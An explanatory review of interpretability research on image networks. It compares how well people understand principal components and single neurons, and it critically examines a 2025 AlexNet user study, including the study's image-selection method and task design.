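# Do people understand principal components of image networks better than single neurons?

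## Neurons, directions and principal components

Image-recognition networks learn from labelled photographs to name what a picture shows. They compute several layers of intermediate numbers between the picture and the name, and interpretability researchers try to work out which visual patterns those numbers represent. To explain a layer, researchers usually study single neurons, which are the layer's individual outputs, by showing people images that make a given neuron respond strongly. They can also study principal components, which are weighted mixtures of neurons along which the layer's outputs vary greatly.

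Only one study has compared how well people understand principal components and single neurons. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, tested 22 people on the image network AlexNet and found principal components easier to interpret on average. Other human studies cover neurons alone or compare them with mixtures of neurons produced by other methods. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the mixtures and in the tasks participants do, so both need careful definition.

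### From an image to layers of channels

A convolutional network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer slides a set of small filters across these grids. A filter is a block of weights. At each position, the layer multiplies the values under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid. Each filter produces one grid, called a channel. The next layer takes these channels as input and repeats the operation with filters that span all of them. After most layers the network applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. At some points it also pools, keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer gives mostly correct labels.

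*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes a layer's output as a cube. Two of its dimensions are positions in the image, and the third is the channel. Each cell holds an activation, the strength of one filter's response at one position, and the paper calls each cell a neuron. User studies usually treat the entire channel as one neuron, because the same filter produces all of its activations. From here on, "neuron" therefore means one output unit of a layer, which in a convolutional layer is one channel.

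The values of all channels at a single position form an activation vector, which lists every neuron's output for that patch of the image. In a layer with 512 channels, each vector has 512 numbers. One photograph gives hundreds of vectors, because the network applies the same neurons to hundreds of overlapping patches. Fully connected layers, which often come last, have no positions. Each of their neurons takes every output of the previous layer as input, so each image gives only one activation vector.

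Four networks appear repeatedly in the experiments, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. AlexNet, from 2012, has five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected ones (fc1 to fc3). VGG16 has a similar structure, but with 13 convolutional layers and smaller filters. InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, won the 2014 ImageNet classification contest and applies filters of several sizes in parallel, in blocks with names such as mixed4c. ResNet50 has 50 layers and uses shortcuts that add a block's input to its output.

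The part of the image that can influence a given output is its receptive field. For networks with a single path from input to output, such as AlexNet and VGG16, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the width r from the filter widths k and the strides s, a stride being the number of cells a filter moves at each step:

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

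In AlexNet, conv1 uses filters 11 pixels wide with a stride of 4, so its neurons respond to patches 11 pixels across. With the later filters and pooling steps included, the formula gives patches 51 pixels across for conv2 and 163 for conv5, in an image 224 pixels wide. A conv5 neuron's patch could cover most of a dog, while a conv1 neuron can respond to little more than an edge or a spot of colour.

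The theoretical receptive field is an upper limit on the region that affects a neuron. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) showed that influence on the neuron follows a bell-shaped curve across this field, and that the effective region occupies only a fraction of it. If an experimenter crops image patches to the full receptive field, people may see a large area that barely affected the neuron.

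### Directions and bases

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a direction as a linear combination of neurons in a layer. In a layer with two neurons, for instance, the direction u = (0.6, 0.8) stands for 0.6 times the first neuron's output plus 0.8 times the second's. The response of a direction u to an image x is the dot product f(x) · u, where f(x) is the activation vector. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) also uses this notation for single neurons, treating each as the direction with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on all the others. Researchers can do anything with a direction that they can do with a neuron, such as finding the images that activate it most.

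A basis is the set of directions a researcher chooses to describe a layer. In linear algebra, a basis has exactly as many directions as the layer has neurons, the minimum needed to rebuild any activation vector. Interpretability papers also use the word loosely for larger or smaller sets.

A layer's activations can be described in infinitely many bases, and it isn't obvious that the neurons are a special one. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested this on the 256 neurons of conv5 in an AlexNet trained to recognise places. It applied a random rotation, which replaced the neurons with 256 perpendicular directions, each a mixture of the neurons, without losing information. If the neurons were interpretable only by chance, the rotated directions should have scored as well on the paper's automatic measure of interpretability, but the score fell as the rotation grew larger.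 *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reports a similar impression from looking at images, that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do.

So people understand single neurons better than random mixtures of them. This doesn't show whether people understand neurons better than principal components, which are also a rotation of the neurons, but one that the layer's activity determines.

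### Finding the principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes four steps.

1. Collect activation vectors. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, ran a million ImageNet images through InceptionV1 and kept one vector per image, from a random position. Always taking the centre would have favoured whatever tends to appear in the middle of photographs. They borrowed this procedure from Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*.
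2. Compute the mean vector μ and subtract it from every activation vector a, so that the data centre on zero.
3. Form the covariance matrix C = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ − μ)(aᵢ − μ)ᵀ, where N is the number of vectors. Its diagonal holds each neuron's variance. The other entries record how far each pair of neurons rises and falls together.
4. Find the eigenvectors of C, the directions u for which Cu = λu, and sort them by their eigenvalues λ from largest to smallest.

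The eigenvectors are the principal components. They are perpendicular to one another, and the eigenvalue of each equals the variance of the layer's activations along it. The first component is thus the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to the first, and so on until there are as many components as neurons. (If some neurons are exact mixtures of others, the last components have zero variance.)

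Step 1 can be done in more than one way, so two groups could run PCA on the same layer and get different components. Klindt and colleagues, for example, average each channel over all positions before looking for directions. This yields one vector per image but mixes together whatever appears in different parts of the image.

The share of the total variance that the first k components capture is their cumulative explained variance:

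EV(k) = (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λₙ)

where n is the number of neurons. For a set of k neurons the formula is the same, with each neuron's own variance in place of λ. The denominator doesn't change, because rotating a basis leaves the total variance as it was.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, each with a variance of 5, and a covariance of 4 between them, so they mostly fire together. The eigenvalues of this covariance matrix are 9 and 1. The first component, which weights both neurons equally, explains 90% of the variance, while either neuron alone explains 50%. PCA chooses its components to maximize explained variance, so no single direction can explain more than the first component, and no set of k perpendicular directions can explain more than the first k components. But a direction that explains much of the variance may still have no pattern that a person can recognize. Dey and colleagues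 (2025) use explained variance to measure completeness, meaning how much of a layer's activity an explanation covers, and test interpretability separately.

A component also differs from a neuron in having two meaningful ends. Its value can be positive or negative, whereas a neuron's output after a ReLU is never negative. In the 2020 paper by Dey and colleagues, the two ends represent opposite concepts, with the average activation vector in the middle. The choice of which end is positive is arbitrary, and someone who looks only at the images with the highest values will see half of what the component represents.

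### Showing what a direction responds to

People can't tell what a direction represents from its list of weights, so researchers turn directions into images. This is called feature visualization, and it comes in two forms.

Synthetic images come from optimization. The procedure starts with random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the response f(x) · u, and nudges all the pixels in the direction that increases it:

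x ← x + η ∇ₓ(f(x) · u)

Here η is a small step size and ∇ₓ is the gradient, the list of those pixel-by-pixel effects. Repeating the step many times is called gradient ascent. Without constraints, it tends to produce high-frequency noise that activates the network but looks like static. *Feature Visualization* surveys the remedies: penalizing fine-grained noise, jittering or rotating the image between steps so that only robust patterns survive, or restricting the search to images that score as realistic under a separate model. The last remedy gives the most lifelike images, but it may be unclear how much of each image came from the network under study and how much from the separate model.

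Natural exemplars are real images or patches that strongly activate the direction. Researchers find them by running a large image collection through the network and sorting by response, which requires no optimization.

Synthetic images help show what causes a neuron to respond, because everything in them is there to raise the response. Photographs also contain things that don't affect the response, but they are more varied. *Feature Visualization* describes an InceptionV1 neuron whose synthetic image suggests the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When it optimized several images at once and forced them to differ, some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responds to fur texture instead. Real photographs broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur. Someone who saw only the first image would have described the neuron confidently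 but incorrectly.

Both forms usually show the extreme of a direction. Dey and colleagues (2020) instead showed the whole range of a component. They took evenly spaced points between its lowest and highest observed values, converted each point back into an activation vector, and optimized an image to reproduce that vector's pattern. Some visual property should change gradually across the resulting row of images.

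### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The main argument for looking beyond single neurons is that many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* calls such neurons polysemantic, and its standard example is unit 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The synthetic images for this unit contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate elements, which is evidence against the unit responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share.

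According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a layer encodes more patterns than it has neurons, by placing them on directions that are not perpendicular. Klindt and colleagues illustrate the idea with two neurons and three kinds of image: horses, cars and cats. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can fit three, one for each kind of image, if they need not be perpendicular. The patterns then interfere with each other. If the directions are 120 degrees apart, a response of 1 along the cat direction also registers as −0.5 along each of the others. A network can tolerate this interference if the patterns seldom occur together.

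The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, terms that people often treat as synonyms. If one pattern raises two neurons equally, and another raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount, each neuron responds to both patterns. The patterns still lie on perpendicular directions, so a change of basis separates them. With three patterns on two neurons, no perpendicular basis can give each pattern its own direction. A polysemantic neuron is therefore a reason to try other directions, but it doesn't show which kind to try.

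### What counts as interpretable

In 2020 Dey and colleagues interpreted their rows of images themselves, and acknowledged that an observer who expects a certain property to change is more likely to notice it changing. Human experiments replace the researcher's impression with participants' performance on a task. Klindt and colleagues describe this as a pragmatic move that turns whether something is interpretable into a measurement of human judgment. In a forced-choice task, a participant picks one of two options, so guessing gives 50% correct, and a direction counts as more interpretable the further people score above that.

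However, the studies used different tasks, which measure different things. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues equate interpretability with visual coherence, meaning that people should recognise the pattern common to a direction's most activating images and pick it out in a new image. In the AlexNet study of principal components, participants saw the same row of images in order and shuffled, and were asked which version showed a coherent transition. In a third design, which Colin and colleagues attribute to Zimmermann and colleagues in 2021, participants predicted how an intervention such as covering part of an image would change a neuron's response.

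A direction could do well on one of these and badly on another. A row of patches that goes steadily from dark to bright is easy to tell from a shuffled one, even for someone who can't name any object or texture in it. A neuron might have ten clear dog faces at its top end and a jumble of images below. People would match the faces easily but might find the full row impossible to order. Even a polysemantic neuron can pass a matching task if the new image shows a car and some of the reference images do too. Accuracies of 80% on ordering and 80% on matching therefore measure different things, and neither shows that the network relies on the direction when it classifies an image. Colin and colleagues add such reliance as a separate requirement, which they check by calculation rather than by asking people.

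## When principal components match meaningful features, and when they do not

PCA chooses directions by variance alone, so a component matches something a person could name only if the layer's features happen to line up with its variance. A feature here means a visual property, such as fur or the tilt of an edge, whose strength the layer encodes along some direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat an activation vector as a sum of such directions:

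a = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, which we can take to have length 1, and fᵢ is the feature's strength in the image. If the features vary independently, with variances v₁, v₂ and so on, the covariance matrix is

C = v₁w₁w₁ᵀ + v₂w₂w₂ᵀ + …

When the directions are perpendicular, multiplying C by w₁ gives v₁w₁, because all the other terms vanish. So w₁ is an eigenvector of C, and therefore a principal component. PCA thus recovers features exactly if they are perpendicular, uncorrelated and unequal in variance, but we have no particular reason to expect a trained network to meet all of these conditions.

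### A graded attribute shared between neurons

Suppose an attribute s, such as brightness, raises two neurons' activations equally, and each neuron adds independent noise. If s has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.1, each neuron has a variance of 1.1, and their covariance is 1. The covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 2.1 and 0.1. The first component weights the neurons equally and explains 95% of the total variance, while each neuron explains 50%. Combining the neurons also cancels some of the noise, so noise makes up 5% of the component's variance, compared with 9% of each neuron's.

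The component summarizes the layer better than either neuron does, but it is hardly easier to understand. Sorting images by either neuron's response gives nearly the same progression from dark to bright as sorting them by the component. The only thing a viewer would miss is that the two neurons duplicate each other.

PCA helps more when a ReLU has split an attribute in two. Suppose s is spread evenly from −1 (an edge with its dark side on the left) to 1 (an edge with its dark side on the right). One neuron outputs s when s is positive, the other outputs −s when s is negative, and each outputs zero otherwise. The first component is the difference between the two neurons' outputs, which equals s up to a scaling factor and explains 80% of the variance. The component's images would cover the entire range, unlike those of either neuron.

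Networks can also learn principal components during training. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress six features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. The features came in three pairs, and the members of a pair always appeared together, though with unrelated strengths. When features were present in fewer than about 5% of inputs, the networks gave each of the six its own direction. As features became more common, the networks reduced one pair after another to its first principal component, (a + b)/√2, and discarded the difference between a and b. Once features were present in more than about half of the inputs, the solution was equivalent to PCA. The experiment suggests that PCA suits features that are common and occur together, although the inputs were random numbers rather than photographs.

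### Two rare features on overlapping directions

Suppose a layer encodes two unrelated features, fur and wheels, along directions 60 degrees apart. Fur lies along (1, 0) and wheels along (0.5, 0.866). Each appears in one in 1,000 photographs, independently of the other and with equal strength, so a collection of 100,000 photographs probably contains none with both. The first principal component's eigenvalue is three times the second's, and the responses are as follows.

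| Direction | Response to fur | Response to wheels | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 62.5% |
| Second neuron (0, 1) | 0 | 0.866 | 37.5% |
| First component (0.866, 0.5) | 0.866 | 0.866 | 75% |
| Second component (0.5, −0.866) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 25% |

The first component lies halfway between the two feature directions, and its most activating images are an even mixture of furry animals and wheels. It is polysemantic, even though one neuron in the layer responds only to wheels. The first neuron responds to both features, but its strongest images would all show fur, because wheels activate it only half as strongly. Elhage and colleagues saw this pattern in some of their toy networks, where a neuron's highest activations came almost entirely from one feature and its lower ones from several.

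Principal components cannot isolate both features here because they must be perpendicular to each other. A direction that responds to fur and ignores wheels must be perpendicular to the wheel direction, so it is (0.866, −0.5). The direction that responds to wheels alone is (0, 1). These two directions are 120 degrees apart, so no set of perpendicular directions can contain both. The neurons are perpendicular too, but in this example the second one happens to lie along (0, 1) and so isolates wheels. If the fur and wheel features were instead at (0.866, 0.5) and (0, 1), the first neuron would isolate fur and the second would mix the two. With other placements, both neurons would mix them.

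If fur instead had four times the variance of wheels, the first component would lie only 7 degrees from the fur direction. People would probably call it a fur component, although it would still respond to wheels at 0.6.

PCA can also fail to recover perpendicular features when their variances are equal. If fur lies along (1, 0) and wheels along (0, 1) with the same variance, both eigenvalues are equal. Every direction in the plane then explains half of the variance, so the variance doesn't determine which direction comes first. In a real sample, small chance differences in variance will determine which mixture of fur and wheels becomes the first component, even though each neuron in this example responds to only one feature. Components are also unstable when the eigenvalues are nearly equal, so a second sample of images could give noticeably different ones.

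The second component in the table also has wheels at one end and fur at the other. Two ends are useful for an attribute such as brightness, which has opposites, but fur can only be present or absent. A viewer who tries to work out how fur turns into wheels is looking for a connection that doesn't exist. Moving a short way from the middle of the axis in either direction also makes one neuron's activation negative, which is impossible after a ReLU, so synthetic images can only approximate those points.

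The cases so far have only as many features as neurons. If a layer holds more, neither neurons nor components can match every feature one to one, since PCA returns at most one component per neuron. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the limiting case of two sparse features stored in a single dimension. Neurons and components both provide linear readouts, and a linear readout here leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A readout followed by a ReLU recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer.

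PCA might still be useful on a restricted set of images. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store 20 features in 10 dimensions. The features were split into two groups of 10, and the features in each group occurred together. Within each group, their directions came out nearly perpendicular. If image networks do the same, animal features might be perpendicular to each other even though they overlap with building features. PCA on animal photographs alone could then work better than PCA on all of ImageNet, though the perpendicular features would still need unequal variances for PCA to separate them.

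### Why ReLU may favour neurons

In a layer with no activation function, researchers could rotate the activations and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights without changing what the network computes, so no direction would be special. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a privileged basis when something in the architecture makes certain directions special. ReLU does this because it acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns the activation vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the network's computation depends on the neurons' axes.

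This makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When each feature was present in at least 30% of inputs, every neuron handled a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1%, all of them were highly polysemantic. Rare features therefore weaken the case for neurons as well as for components.

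In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested whether the activation function causes the alignment. He trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, with activation functions that acted along axes other than the neurons. He then swept a narrow cone through the activation space and counted the activation vectors inside it at each angle. After training, the vectors clustered around the new axes rather than the neurons. Activations therefore align with neurons only because standard activation functions operate on them.

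A theorem in *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) makes the argument more exact. It applies to two networks whose activations are linear transformations of each other in two successive layers. ReLU puts a kink in a neuron's response where its input crosses zero, and an invertible linear map can't remove a kink, so the map must match single neurons in one network with single neurons in the other, up to scaling. This holds only for neurons that the task uses, meaning that some inputs push them across zero and the next layer depends on the result.

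Evidence is mixed on whether neurons match between separately trained image networks. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that convolutional networks trained from different starting weights develop similar, though not identical, neuron axes. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found consistent axes across architectures and training objectives. But in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023), neurons matched less well between two trained networks than between two untrained ones, except in the narrowest networks. The same paper did find that individual neuron directions matter, because the network's representations still depended on the basis after layers were frozen, their outputs rotated and the rest of the network retrained.

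The choice of axes can also affect accuracy. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 networks either to share the neuron axes of a reference network or to avoid them, and those that shared them classified images better. Some of that gap may arise simply because training forced the other networks away from solutions they would otherwise have reached.

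Klindt and colleagues connect the argument to interpretability. After a ReLU, some inputs leave only one neuron above zero, so that neuron alone must represent them. They predicted that neurons which tend to be active alone would be more interpretable, and found this in a ResNet50 layer, using an automatic score of the similarity between the images that activate a neuron most. When they added pairs of neurons together, most sums scored worse than the better neuron of the pair, but a good fraction scored higher, and pairs with correlated activity gained slightly more. This roughly matches the brightness and fur examples, which suggest that combining neurons helps when they share a feature and hurts when each already has its own.

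None of these results compares neurons with principal components. Experiments would have to test whether PCA gains more interpretability from using correlations between neurons than it loses by leaving the neurons' axes.

### Tests with known attributes

The 2020 study by Dey and colleagues tested PCA on a layer whose attributes they had built in. They made a bank of 28 Gabor filters, each 7 pixels wide. A Gabor filter responds to a small patch of parallel stripes that fades towards its edges:

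g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ + ψ), with x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ

The frequency 1/λ sets how closely the stripes are packed, the angle θ sets their tilt, and the phase ψ sets where the dark and light stripes fall. The researchers drew these three values at random for each filter, collected the bank's activations, and looked for directions along which only one of them changed.

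They compared four methods, each with three and with six dimensions. PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed angle both times. Independent component analysis (ICA), which searches for directions with statistically independent responses and doesn't require the directions to be perpendicular, recovered all three features. Non-negative matrix factorization, which rebuilds activations by adding non-negative amounts of non-negative directions, recovered none. Locally linear embedding, a nonlinear method designed to preserve each point's relation to its nearest neighbours, also recovered none.

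Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA may have missed angle because its components must be perpendicular. Their second experiment only partly fits this explanation. They took 16 components from each of the first two layers of InceptionV1 and looked for seven attributes: the same three Gabor properties and four colour contrasts. ICA recovered all seven in both layers. PCA missed green/red contrast in both layers and frequency in the first. It found angle in both, so requiring perpendicular components doesn't always prevent PCA from finding angle.

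The comparison with ICA is more informative than the list of attributes PCA missed, because both methods were applied to the same space. The researchers used scikit-learn's ICA, which first reduces the data to its leading principal components. The attributes that PCA missed were therefore present in that space but did not lie along PCA's axes. The same happened with fur and wheels, where the two components together held all the information but neither isolated a feature.

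The failure of non-negative factorization is probably weaker evidence. The researchers wanted to see one value of an attribute turn into another, such as a light/dark edge becoming a dark/light one. A direction that starts at zero can show something appearing but not turning into its opposite. The test therefore suited attributes with two opposite values, which are common in the first layers of an image network. Non-negative factorization might still do well on object parts.

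The main weakness is confirmation bias, which the researchers warned of, since they were the only judges and knew which attributes they hoped to find. They published the images so that others could check their readings. For InceptionV1, the expected answers were themselves hypotheses, taken from a catalogue of neurons that Olah and colleagues had sorted by hand. The researchers left the higher layers for later work, partly because they had no clear hypotheses about what to look for there.

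They also didn't ask whether neurons would have been easier to understand. Each neuron in the Gabor bank has one fixed frequency, angle and phase, so its images would show a single striped pattern, which would probably be quite readable. But no single neuron's images could show what happens as the frequency changes. The 2025 AlexNet study by Dey and colleagues was the first to compare components and neurons directly.

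## The AlexNet experiment comparing principal components with neurons

The experiment grew out of a master's thesis in engineering at the University of Waterloo, *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization* (Dey, 2021). Dey compared principal components with neurons in AlexNet and concluded that components give more complete explanations that are easier to interpret. Dey published the journal article in 2025 with Eric Taylor, Alexander Wong, Bryan Tripp and Graham Taylor. They posted it as a revision of the preprint of their 2020 paper on InceptionV1, so a search for the AlexNet study can turn up the older text instead.

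The AlexNet study follows the 2020 method of collecting activations, choosing a set of directions and showing images along each one. But it uses real images instead of synthetic ones and tests other people instead of relying on the researchers' own interpretations.

### Building the rows of images

For each layer, Dey and colleagues collected one activation vector per ImageNet photograph, as in their 2020 work. They recorded the values before the ReLU, so a neuron's value could be negative.

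Recording before the ReLU removes one advantage components might otherwise have. In the earlier example, a ReLU split an edge attribute s between two neurons, and a component was needed to recombine the halves. Before the ReLU, the first neuron's value is s and the second's is −s, so either neuron alone covers the whole range of s.

But the choice also makes neurons' rows include differences that the next layer never receives, since the ReLU turns both −8 and −2 into 0. If a neuron's values run from −10 to 10, half of its row lies below zero, and the images there need not form any visible order. The negative half should still be readable in conv1, but not necessarily in deeper layers. A conv1 value is a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant, so swapping light and dark in a patch roughly reverses the value's sign.

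The researchers then fitted PCA and ranked both the components and the neurons by variance, since nobody can look at every direction in a wide layer. The layer fc1, for example, has 4,096 neurons. Explaining 80% of its variance takes 42 components (about 1%) or 2,782 neurons (about 68%). Dey and colleagues needed about two minutes to interpret each direction in their 2020 work on InceptionV1. At that pace, interpreting the 42 components would take under an hour and a half, and interpreting the 2,782 neurons would take about 93 hours.

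Ranking by variance also affects which neurons people see. A neuron whose activation is 10 for one photograph in 1,000 and 0 for the rest has a variance of about 0.1. It ranks below a neuron whose activation is 0 for half of all photographs and 2 for the rest, which has a variance of 1. Yet the first neuron, which is more selective, might well be easier to understand. The study's conclusion is therefore about the highest-variance components and neurons, and it could differ for neurons that a researcher picked for their selectivity.

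The researchers again spaced target points evenly over the observed range of each component or neuron. In 2020, Dey and colleagues had also tried spacing the points so that equal numbers of observed activations fell between them. Most activations were at or near zero, so this method put too many points there and produced less informative images. Uniform spacing gives more of the row to rare, strong responses.

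For each target point p, they searched for the image patches whose activation vectors a had the smallest distance to it:

‖a − p‖² = (a₁ − p₁)² + (a₂ − p₂)² + … + (aₙ − pₙ)²

Each patch was as large as the layer's receptive field, so the rows range from tiny scraps in conv1 to whole images in fc1.

The 2020 method matched only the angle between activation vectors. The new distance also counts their length, so a faint and a strong version of the same pattern can appear at different points in the row. Dey describes the new method as simple and greatly improved, and says it makes it possible to study every layer of AlexNet. The method also searches for real patches, so an optimizer can't be responsible for how the images look.

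### Why the researchers did not maximize activation

Dey and colleagues preferred the nearest patches over the most activating ones because maximization makes it harder to isolate the effect of a single direction.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, each measured from its mean, and we want to show what the first neuron represents at a value of 10. The target point is (10, 0, 0). Patch A has activations (12, 9, −8), and patch B has (9, 1, −1). Maximization picks A because its first neuron has the higher value, 12 rather than 9. But A also has unusual values on the other two neurons, and a viewer can't tell which parts of the picture belong to which neuron. The squared distance from the target is 4 + 81 + 64 = 149 for A and 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for B, so the nearest-patch search picks B, whose other two neurons are close to their means.

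This only works if the collection contains a patch like B. If every patch that excites the first neuron also excites others, the search returns something else, and viewers can't tell from the row how far its images are from their targets.

### The task and the result

Twenty-two people took part, under ethics approval from the University of Guelph. For each component or neuron, Dey and colleagues showed them two versions of the same row, one in the correct order and one shuffled at random. Participants had to choose the version with a coherent transition from left to right.

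On average, people were more accurate with components than with neurons in every layer, and the gaps were widest in conv2, fc1 and fc2. Dey and colleagues call components "significantly more interpretable than neurons" in the article's abstract.

The design avoids the confirmation bias that weakened the 2020 work because the correct answer depends only on which row the researchers shuffled. Participants don't need to form a hypothesis about the direction, and nobody has to decide whether "fur" and "shaggy texture" count as the same description. The task also uses the whole range of each direction instead of only one extreme.

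The human comparison covers only AlexNet. The article's online demonstration also shows components from two ResNets and from ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (a network that divides an image into a grid of patches and relates them to one another). But it shows neurons only for AlexNet, so visitors can judge whether the other networks' components look coherent, though not compare them with those networks' neurons.

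### What a correct answer shows

Dey and colleagues reason that continuity is the defining feature of these rows, so a person who can't tell the real order from a random one can't interpret the direction. A correct choice isn't enough to show understanding, though, because a person may see that something changes steadily without being able to say what.

A direction can pass the test even when no single property changes along it. In the earlier example of fur and wheels on overlapping directions, the first component responded equally to both. Its row would begin with patches that contain neither and end with a mixture of furry animals and wheels. In a shuffled row, the animals and wheels would be scattered among the other patches. Most people could tell the two rows apart, so the component would score well despite being polysemantic.

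Polysemantic neurons can pass in the same way, so this flaw doesn't obviously favour components. But it means higher accuracy for components isn't evidence that they are less polysemantic, and polysemanticity was the main reason for looking beyond neurons.

Simple visual properties could also explain some of the difference. Many neurons probably respond more strongly to busy, high-contrast patches than to plain ones, so a high-variance component might mostly track how busy a patch is. People can easily see that a row running from clear sky to dense foliage is ordered, but knowing that the patches get busier explains little about what a layer has learned. Experimenters could test this by choosing patches of equal brightness and contrast for each row. They could also ask participants to describe the change in words, then see whether other people can use the description to place new images in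 the row.

### Whether the search for nearest patches handicaps neurons

Participants might also have done worse with neurons because of how the researchers chose the images. The experiment didn't test this explanation, so the following analysis is based on the method.

A target point needs a value for every direction in the layer, including those that the row isn't about. In the 2020 method, Dey and colleagues set the other coordinates of a component to zero, which corresponds to their average. Suppose the AlexNet rows follow the same rule for components and neurons alike, as the aim of isolating one direction suggests. The target is then μ + tu, where μ is the mean activation vector, u is the direction and t is the position along the row. The squared distance from a patch to the target is

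D = (s − t)² + R

where s is the patch's own value along u, measured from the mean, and R is its squared distance from average on everything else.

Only the first term changes along the row. A patch that is close to average in every other respect has a small R, which improves its chance of being chosen at every point. If t covers a wide range, such a patch isn't chosen at the ends, because its s is too far from the target. If t covers a narrow range, it can be chosen at every point. The row then shows much the same images from left to right, so shuffling them changes little and participants have to guess.

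The second component in the fur and wheels example shows how this can happen. Furry patches have the highest value along it, 0.5, and wheels have the lowest, −0.5. At the top end of the row, a furry patch matches the target value exactly, so (s − t)² is 0. But it also responds strongly along the first component, which makes R 0.75. A patch with neither fur nor wheels has a squared distance of just 0.25, all of it from the first term. The nearest patches are therefore blank at the fur end, and by symmetry at the wheel end too. Maximization would have found fur immediately. (The blank row here belongs to a component, so any handicap comes from low variance rather than from being a neuron.)

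In fc1, low variance is mainly a problem for neurons. The first 42 components together explain 80% of the variance, as do the top 2,782 neurons, so these components have on average about 66 times the variance of those neurons. To see how this affects the search, we can scale the layer's total variance to 10,000, which puts a typical image at a distance of 100 from the mean.

| | Average component among the first 42 | Average neuron among the top 2,782 |
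|---|---|---|
| Share of the layer's variance | 1.9% | 0.029% |
| Variance, with a total of 10,000 | 190 | 2.9 |
| Standard deviation | 14 | 1.7 |
| Distance to a point three standard deviations from the mean | 41 | 5 |
| Square of that distance | 1,714 | 26 |

The last line is the margin by which an image with the right value on the direction beats an image with an average value when both have the same R. For the component, the image with the right value still wins if its R is 1,700 higher. For the neuron, it loses if its R is more than 26 higher, a tiny difference when typical squared distances are around 10,000. Taking points further out helps the neuron only a little, since it would need a point at 24 standard deviations to match the component's margin at three.

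These are averages, and the directions at the top of either ranking have more variance than the rest of their group. The calculation also doesn't prove that neurons' rows were monotonous. With many photographs to choose from, there may be plenty of near-average images whose R values differ by less than 26, so the search could still find images that follow the neuron. An easy check would be to record the neuron's actual value for every image in its row and see whether the values rise from left to right as the targets do. If they hardly rise, people's poor accuracy is weak evidence about whether neurons are interpretable.

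This account only partly fits the pattern across layers. The handicap should be greatest in layers with many neurons, where each neuron accounts for a small share of the variance. The gap was among the largest in fc1 and fc2, which have 4,096 neurons each, but also in conv2, which has at most 256.

### The case that neurons deserve the handicap

Dey and colleagues could reply that the search reveals a real weakness of neurons. They argue that neurons are a poor basis for AlexNet because the network uses a distributed code, in which many neurons represent something together. If so, changing one neuron while holding the rest at their averages corresponds to hardly any change in real photographs, and a monotonous row fairly shows how little one neuron does alone. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* makes a similar point with an analogy to English. The 26 letters are a basis for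 the language, but seeing how they combine into words gives much more insight into what it can express.

Correlation between neurons makes the reply stronger. In the earlier example of a layer with two neurons, each has a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4. If the activations follow a bell curve and the first neuron is two standard deviations above its mean, the second will on average be 1.6 standard deviations above its own, give or take 0.6. A target with the first neuron that high and the second at its mean therefore describes an unusual image, because the second neuron is below its expected value by 2.7 times that spread of 0.6. Components are uncorrelated, so a high value on one gives no such reason to expect an unusual value on another. Holding the others at their averages is therefore more natural for components than for neurons.

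The reply is convincing about completeness, because someone who studies fc1 one neuron at a time will need many neurons to account for its activity. It is less convincing about interpretability, which the study set out to measure separately. If every image that strongly activates a neuron shows a dog's face, people can understand what the neuron responds to, even if it accounts for little of the variance. But the nearest-patch search may never show them those images. Variance would then affect the interpretability scores as well as the completeness scores, and components would gain on both because PCA selects them for high variance.

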